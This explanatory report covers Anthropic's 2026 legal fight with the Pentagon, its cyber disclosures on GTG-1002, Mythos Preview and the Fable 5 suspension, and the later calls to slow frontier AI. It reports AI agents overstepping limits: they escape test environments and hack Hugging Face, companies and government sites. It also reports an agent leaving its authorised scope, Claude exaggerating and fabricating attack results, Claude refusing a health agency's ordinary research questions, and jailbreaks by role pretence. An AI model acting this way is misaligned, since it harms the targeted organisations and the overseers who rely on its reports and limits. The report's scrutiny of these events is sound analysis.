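The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It rested on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the department may do | Exclude a company from supplying national-security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Exclude a company's products from the department's contracts and supply chain |
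| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result by November 2026 | Struck down | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

Section 3252 does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies or require defence contractors to stop unrelated business with it. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of his announcement.

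Customers reacted before any court had ruled on the designation. Defence contractors began reviewing whether to drop Claude, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. One partner switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons. The designation therefore also harmed companies that had built products on Claude and had no part in the dispute.

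### Essential and dangerous in the same week

Lin thought the government's behaviour undermined its claim that Anthropic was a threat. A company cannot easily be both so essential that the government must force it to supply the military and so hostile that the military must remove its product. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

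The military also kept using Claude to support American operations in the Iran war after the contract talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By April, the White House was discussing joint work on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

A more charitable reading is that a government can reasonably consider a product vital and its supplier a risk, because the more an army depends on something, the more harm a supplier can do by withholding it. Both of Hegseth's threats would have ended Anthropic's say over how the military used Claude, one by compelling the company and the other by excluding it.

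That explains why the department wanted different terms, but not why it accused Anthropic of possible sabotage. Michael wrote in his memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new model before installing it. The government did not dispute this evidence and stopped relying on the claim about deployed models. Outsiders could check this claim of danger, which came from the government rather than a developer, only because a lawsuit forced officials to produce their records.

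### Two courts and two answers

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. According to the legal publisher Chambers, she found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had punished it for protected speech, denied it due process, and acted outside the statute without following the required procedures. Lin called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her order did not require the department to use Claude, and left it free to switch to another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed, but did not seek an emergency stay.

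The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges treated AI's importance to the military as a reason to rule against Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

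On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open disagreement about contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain why less drastic measures would not work. On motive, she pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

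On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not alter the model afterwards. The department had not given the notice the law required, but the majority considered this a harmless error.

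The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority considered reasonable grounds for concern. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would break its terms. Lin had discussed what appear to be the same incidents and given them little weight. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that section 4713 also required malicious intent.

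The two rulings on the statutes can both stand, because "any person" covers more than "an adversary", but they conflict on motive. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused to accept a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's conclusion, since he tied the threat to the contract two days before Amodei's public refusal. But newspapers had been covering the quarrel since January, and a contract dispute with the military does not explain why Trump banned Claude at agencies with no military role. The section 4713 case did not cover that wider ban, so the D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower action.

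On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The parties had not settled by that day, when Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

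### Who should decide what the military does with a model?

The department's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and courts can stop an unlawful order, but Amodei was not elected. According to S&P Global, the department's position was that a private company could not dictate how the military used its tools in a national-security emergency. Michael told the court that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. If that is what they meant, the requirement would be a serious defect in a system that soldiers rely on in combat.

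Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a department spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, Anthropic's restrictions would seldom have stopped the department from doing what it wanted. The department could still object to letting a company interpret those restrictions. For example, Anthropic might classify a naval gun that fires on approaching boats without waiting for an order as lethal autonomous warfare, while an admiral might consider it ordinary self-defence.

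Anthropic defended its limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that the developer understood the model's failures best. On surveillance, it argued that the law was written before AI could analyse so much information about so many people, so a promise to act lawfully protected Americans less than it seemed to. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

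The argument about weapons is technical and should weaken as models improve. Outsiders have little way to check the testing behind it, though the department can run its own tests. The argument about surveillance is harder to settle by contract. If the law is out of date, Congress should change it, but until then a company has no obligation to sell a tool for a purpose it thinks is dangerous.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, supports the department but agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company supplying a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, but it does not by itself justify punishing this one. The department also argued that ordinary purchasing rules would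 not keep Claude out of its contractors' products. Lin replied that Michael had not raised this in his memo, and that existing rules appeared to deal with subcontractors.

### What OpenAI and other rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Extracts that OpenAI published show that the agreement allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The weapons clause applied where law or department policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans. OpenAI claimed roughly the same limits as Anthropic but expressed them largely through existing law, while Anthropic wanted prohibitions that would also cover uses the law did not address.

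OpenAI also relied on a "safety layer" of technical controls around the model. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer, so his claim needs independent evidence. But if the layer can block requests, OpenAI may have more practical control over its model than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. The department would then have accepted technical control by OpenAI that it had feared from Anthropic.

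xAI and Google also reportedly agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Hegseth had told Amodei at their meeting that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. With several companies competing for the work, each refusal gave the others an opportunity, which made it hard for any one of them to insist on limits.

The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity. TechNet, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic was a member, also filed a brief for Anthropic. Its members sell to the government too and had reason to fear the same treatment.

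### Strategic importance as a reason for control

In 2025, OpenAI wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to get turbines and transformers for data centres. A year later, Hegseth proposed using the same law to take a developer's product on the government's terms. Officials who believe that a model is vital to national security have a reason to help its developer, but also to override the developer if it refuses what they ask.

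Anthropic's asset claims did not necessarily cause the dispute. The department knew from its own use how valuable Claude was, and Hegseth would probably have wanted unrestricted access whatever Anthropic had written in 2025. But a company that tells the government its technology is a critical national asset will find it harder to argue later that it is an ordinary seller with ordinary terms. Claims about danger can also weaken a company's position. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a brief that used Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI to support the Pentagon.

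The dispute is also evidence about Anthropic's sincerity. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1.4 per cent of the $7 billion in annual revenue that Amodei reported that October. Anthropic estimated that the designation could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Hegseth had described most of the penalty two days before Amodei refused, so the company knew the risk was large. Anthropic also gained much favourable publicity, and Michael accused it of using the negotiations for public relations. The injunction limited the damage, and Anthropic went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. Still, publicity alone seems a poor reason to risk billions in revenue and lose the contract to a rival.

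The department was acting as a customer, so the dispute does not settle how governments should regulate models sold to the public. An "any lawful use" clause does not require a developer to test a model, publish the results or report an accident, and neither court considered whether such duties would be wise. Anthropic was consistent in asking for compulsory safety tests while refusing to remove its restrictions for the military, because a company can accept public rules about its product and still refuse to sell it for certain purposes.

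The D.C. Circuit's ruling could affect civilian users indirectly. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. Developers might loosen their usage policies to keep federal customers. The public might not notice the change if developers write a separate policy for the government, as Anthropic did.

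## Anthropic's cyber disclosures: the 2025 espionage report and Claude Mythos Preview

On 13 November 2025, a month after David Sacks accused it of fear-mongering, Anthropic announced that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Five months later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company would not sell it to the public. Outsiders could check a good deal of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, but almost nothing in the espionage report.

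### The espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the full account and calls the attackers GTG-1002. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and alerting victims and the authorities. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

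Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved each major step, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They got past Claude's safety training by pretending to be security professionals carrying out legitimate tests. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check all of them.

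Anthropic based its figure of 80 to 90 per cent on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but did not publish the calculation. In the two examples it gave with times, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes, and for two to six hours while a person spent five to twenty minutes. On those figures, people supplied at most about 14 per cent of the working time, which roughly matches the claim. But time is a poor measure of how important their work was, since they had also chosen the targets and built the software that gave Claude its tasks.

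Anthropic also thought the speed of the requests proved that Claude was working autonomously. It first put the rate at thousands of requests per second in its public summary, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody was typing each instruction at that rate, but ordinary hacking software has worked faster than people for decades, so speed does not show how much of the judgement was Claude's.

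Other defenders could do little with the report because Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or malware fingerprints, that would let them search their own records for the same attackers. Anthropic also named no victims and gave no evidence for blaming the Chinese state.

### A senator's alarm and LeCun's reply

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, responded on X that AI would destroy us sooner than we think unless regulation became a national priority at once. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun thought they were using dubious studies to scare everyone so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Republican-led House Homeland Security Committee invited Dario Amodei to testify about the campaign.

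LeCun's criticism of the evidence had some merit, but the report gives little support to his account of the motive. Anthropic asked for more sharing of threat information, better detection and stronger safeguards, not limits on open models, and the attackers had used its own closed model. A legislator might still conclude, as LeCun feared, that open models should be restricted, because nobody can ban the users of a downloaded model. Anthropic also encouraged readers to generalise by writing that the case probably reflected how attackers use other frontier models, although it could see only what happened on Claude.

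Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise and that the attackers used familiar techniques that defenders could already detect. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that refuse requests or invent things for everyone else. Anthropic agreed that the attackers had relied mostly on standard open-source tools, but found this more worrying because a less skilled group could put together the same tools.

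Companies can have good reasons to withhold details of an attack, such as protecting victims or a police investigation, but Anthropic could have shown its records to an independent security firm and let it publish its conclusions. Without that review, readers had to trust Anthropic, which also advised security teams to try AI for defence and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively. The attack may well have happened as described, but an unverified account was weak evidence on which to base a law.

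### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In a blog post that day, the software developer Simon Willison described it as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and said Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back to give the software industry time to prepare (Willison, 2026). According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious security vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely.

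Anthropic therefore offered Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could reach them. It named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for its models.

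On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. It reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. That number comes from Anthropic and its partners, but each flaw can eventually be checked, because the software's maintainers have to confirm it before fixing it.

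### What the outside tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested cyber capabilities since 2023 and got access to Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

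Puzzles test one skill at a time, so UK AISI also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

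A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and so never really showed what it could do against the industrial ones. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

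| Model | Reported | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models by these counts alone. Two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time by chance.

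The simulations also leave out much of what protects a real company. UK AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, so they did not have to break in. The network had no human defenders or defensive software, and the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had got inside. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, and planned new simulations with active defences.

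### Was Mythos overhyped?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw somebody has already described. Anthropic created one of the benchmarks that contributed to Mythos Preview's jump, but independent benchmarks also showed large gains.

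Epoch also explained that some early comparisons had used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received was much better at exploiting flaws. A critic who cited the early results was therefore citing a real test, but not of the model Anthropic was withholding.

The case for a leap in *finding* flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But the partners had sharply increased their spending on the search, so an older model might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security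 researchers, although the model uncovered no new kinds of vulnerability.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Several AI tools had already examined their code, and Mythos Preview found one additional minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Curl was a hard test because it is among the most heavily audited software in the world. Mythos Preview would probably find many more flaws in a bank's neglected internal software.

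Epoch concluded that the capabilities "aren't just 'hype'" and that releasing them widely would force everyone to fix flaws much faster. This supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws, but its claim about finding them remains only partly supported.

### The White House changes its tone

A year earlier, the Trump administration had dismissed this kind of warning. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, he promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* covers the administration's change in attitude and discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

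In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, quickly called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about the risks from Mythos. Banks run a lot of old software and cannot easily shut it down for repairs, so the concern was reasonable even on the more modest reading of the evidence.

By early May, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which was still fighting Anthropic in court. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, citing security. It also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers, which the company denied.

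Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. Anthropic already had nearly two years' experience of such tests, so its rivals were taking on a practice it already followed. One would expect this equally if Anthropic were seeking influence or if officials had seen a dangerous model and wanted to examine the next one, whoever made it.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for these reviews. Developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order kept much of Project Glasswing's approach, and Anthropic later said it had worked closely with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies as they developed it. Anthropic had gained regulatory standing because officials needed to understand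 its model, but that standing did not protect the company ten days after the order.

### Why Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to stop any foreign national from using either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

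The US government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Its reasons are less clear. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, Lutnick told Amodei in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details, and that officials had told it verbally about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

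Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

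Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the government's side at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the rules did not require them to.

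As in the Pentagon dispute, the government made the danger claim and Anthropic played it down. This time, no court made officials produce their analysis. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and Anthropic had a commercial interest because customers were waiting. But if CAISI held the same opinion on 12 June, that is difficult to reconcile with an emergency order.

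### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis was also doubtful. The order was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet restricted foreigners from everywhere. The rules count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model, and Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

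Commerce would probably reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called *distillation*. Anthropic itself had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. So a warning that Anthropic had used to argue for protecting American models could help the government justify taking one off the market. According to the essay, the argument is weak because the mere possibility of reconstructing a technology has not usually counted as releasing it.

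A legal-technology company sued on 23 June. Members of Congress had already asked questions, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new application of export controls to advanced AI.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. This was consistent with its earlier support for compulsory tests. It was also a convenient position for a company whose best product was unavailable, though Anthropic obeyed the order while objecting to it.

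### The terms of the return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed what his letter called "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which he referred to the risks the models "now" presented. Customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

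Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it blocked customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

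Anthropic's further promises included earlier government access to important models, staff to help the testers, and computing power for their research. It also promised to show officials its threat reports before publishing them. That might have helped with GTG-1002, since someone outside the company would at least have seen the report early, but it does not help independent researchers.

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These criteria are sensible, but the Amazon finding, as Anthropic described it, would score low on at least the first two. Anthropic was therefore helping to write a standard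 under which the incident that shut down its model would look minor. It hoped the work would become a basis for industry-wide rules.

The executive order's framework looked less voluntary after June. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request, and Sam Altman complained that this was not quite the best process. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that by September the commerce secretary said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." An official can give a company this kind of approval without outsiders knowing what standard it met.

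### Fear-based marketing

Altman had also criticised the restricted release of models such as Mythos as "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance*, which relays an Ars Technica article. Sacks had made much the same charge before Mythos existed. The independent tests show that Anthropic had built a model unusually good at exploiting software, which answers the part of the charge about capability. They cannot show why Anthropic described the model as it did, or whether the alarm helped it sell other products.

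OpenAI weakened Altman's case in September when it restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities, much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos. Both companies' restrictions may have been marketing through fear, a reasonable precaution, or both.

Exclusivity is the hardest part for Anthropic to defend. On 13 May, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, the security expert Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. He relied on UK AISI's first comparison, which used the weaker version of Mythos and is also described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The partners' version was probably still ahead of GPT-5.5 in May. Even so, UK AISI regarded these skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, which means other developers would reach them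 without trying to copy Anthropic. Keeping Mythos private could therefore give defenders a few months at most.

The absence of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release does not yet show that the warnings were exaggerated, though some sceptics took it as a sign that they were. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards and was worse at exploiting flaws, and a month or two without a disaster is little evidence of what will happen once attackers have had a year to practise.

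It is also unclear how much the restriction cost Anthropic. Holding back its best model should have reduced its sales, which would be evidence of sincerity. But if the company was short of computing power, as the White House claimed, it could not have served many more customers anyway. Anthropic's denial of a shortage is plausible, since it released Fable 5 to the public in June, but checking it would require the company's internal figures.

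The dates are also inconclusive. Anthropic released a public model from the same family nine weeks after warning about Mythos Preview. That may have been long enough to build safeguards, but hardly long enough for every affected organisation to repair its software. The company had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing by mid-June, and Fortune (2026) put its latest valuation at more than $900 billion. Investors may well have seen the warnings as proof of a technical lead. But Anthropic could not easily have prepared 50 organisations in secret, and staying silent about Mythos until after the listing would have been worse.

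At least four of the eleven partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, but they also run or supply much of the world's computing, so almost any sensible list would include them. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people without access to Mythos. This is less true of a bank's private software. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the launch partners, could search its own systems while smaller banks had to wait. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, got a head start on competitors that Anthropic had not chosen.

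A public body could have chosen the partners by published criteria, perhaps giving priority to hospitals, water companies and the volunteers who maintain widely used software. In June, Commerce took over part of the choice for Mythos 5, but it did so by sending one company a letter listing the organisations allowed to use the model.

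## The 2026 calls to slow frontier development and the White House accord

Before the summer of 2026, developers' warnings about frontier models were based mainly on tests and forecasts. Then AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into outside organisations' systems while their developers were training or testing them. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed a call to pace frontier development. The White House responded at the end of the month with a one-page agreement that no court can enforce.

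### What the incidents can prove

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled research environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Claude models had also hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and that Anthropic disclosed another intrusion in September. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents, and that OpenAI officials kept this quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

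Later that month Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI models, revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked American and Australian government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. But earlier the article says only that agents had interacted with American government sites "in unexpected ways".

A break-in is easier to confirm than a test score because the victim has records too, but the developer still has the fullest record of what its agents did. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express, reports that the two groups planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing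 out gaps in the data.

OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the investigators' report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that some of their choices were influenced by a worry that developers might be deterred from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. The public got much better evidence than Anthropic had offered for its 2025 espionage report, but the investigators still depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

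The incidents show that agents can escape test environments and attack targets nobody gave them. Whether that justifies slowing the whole industry depends on the cause. If particular companies contained their agents badly, they could build better test environments without other developers slowing down, but if capable models tend to behave this way, every developer has the problem.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for the second reading, and Anthropic's own incidents give his argument some support. He accepted that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July attack can't confirm that forecast.

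### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, after several alarming weeks. OpenAI had classed Astra's cyber capabilities as "Critical" under its own safety framework. On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, although in 2025 it had offered only voluntary cooperation. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned the same week. Prothom Alo quotes him warning that AI's developers sincerely think it could "kill us all" this decade. Amodei's essay linked to an employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

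Amodei's stated reasons for slowing down were the Hugging Face attack and *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. He thought recursive self-improvement had sped up progress drastically since about the summer and could outpace developers' ability to understand and control their systems.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own in a coherent way, so he thought studying them for such risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study. Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, if developers used it for safety research, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

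1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders continuing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company follows its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how models are trained as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
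3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to make other frontier companies match it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and used the phrase "employee-like access". Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

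Embedded evaluators would let outsiders verify a slowdown, but the slowdown itself comes in step two. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He probably had competition law in mind, since an agreement among leading firms about how fast to improve their products looks a lot like a cartel.

The companies have a legitimate reason to want an agreement. A firm that slows down alone loses customers to a competitor that doesn't, and the world is no safer if that competitor is no more careful. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But because the leaders would keep that advantage, they would give up little, while customers would wait longer for better products and a challenger might find its progress capped before it caught up. Someone other than the leading companies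 would therefore need a say in where the limit is set. Amodei seems to accept this, because he asked for government involvement and time for public debate.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI made the most visible sacrifices. After its two-week pause in the summer, it stopped training its most advanced models in September. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic announced in August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

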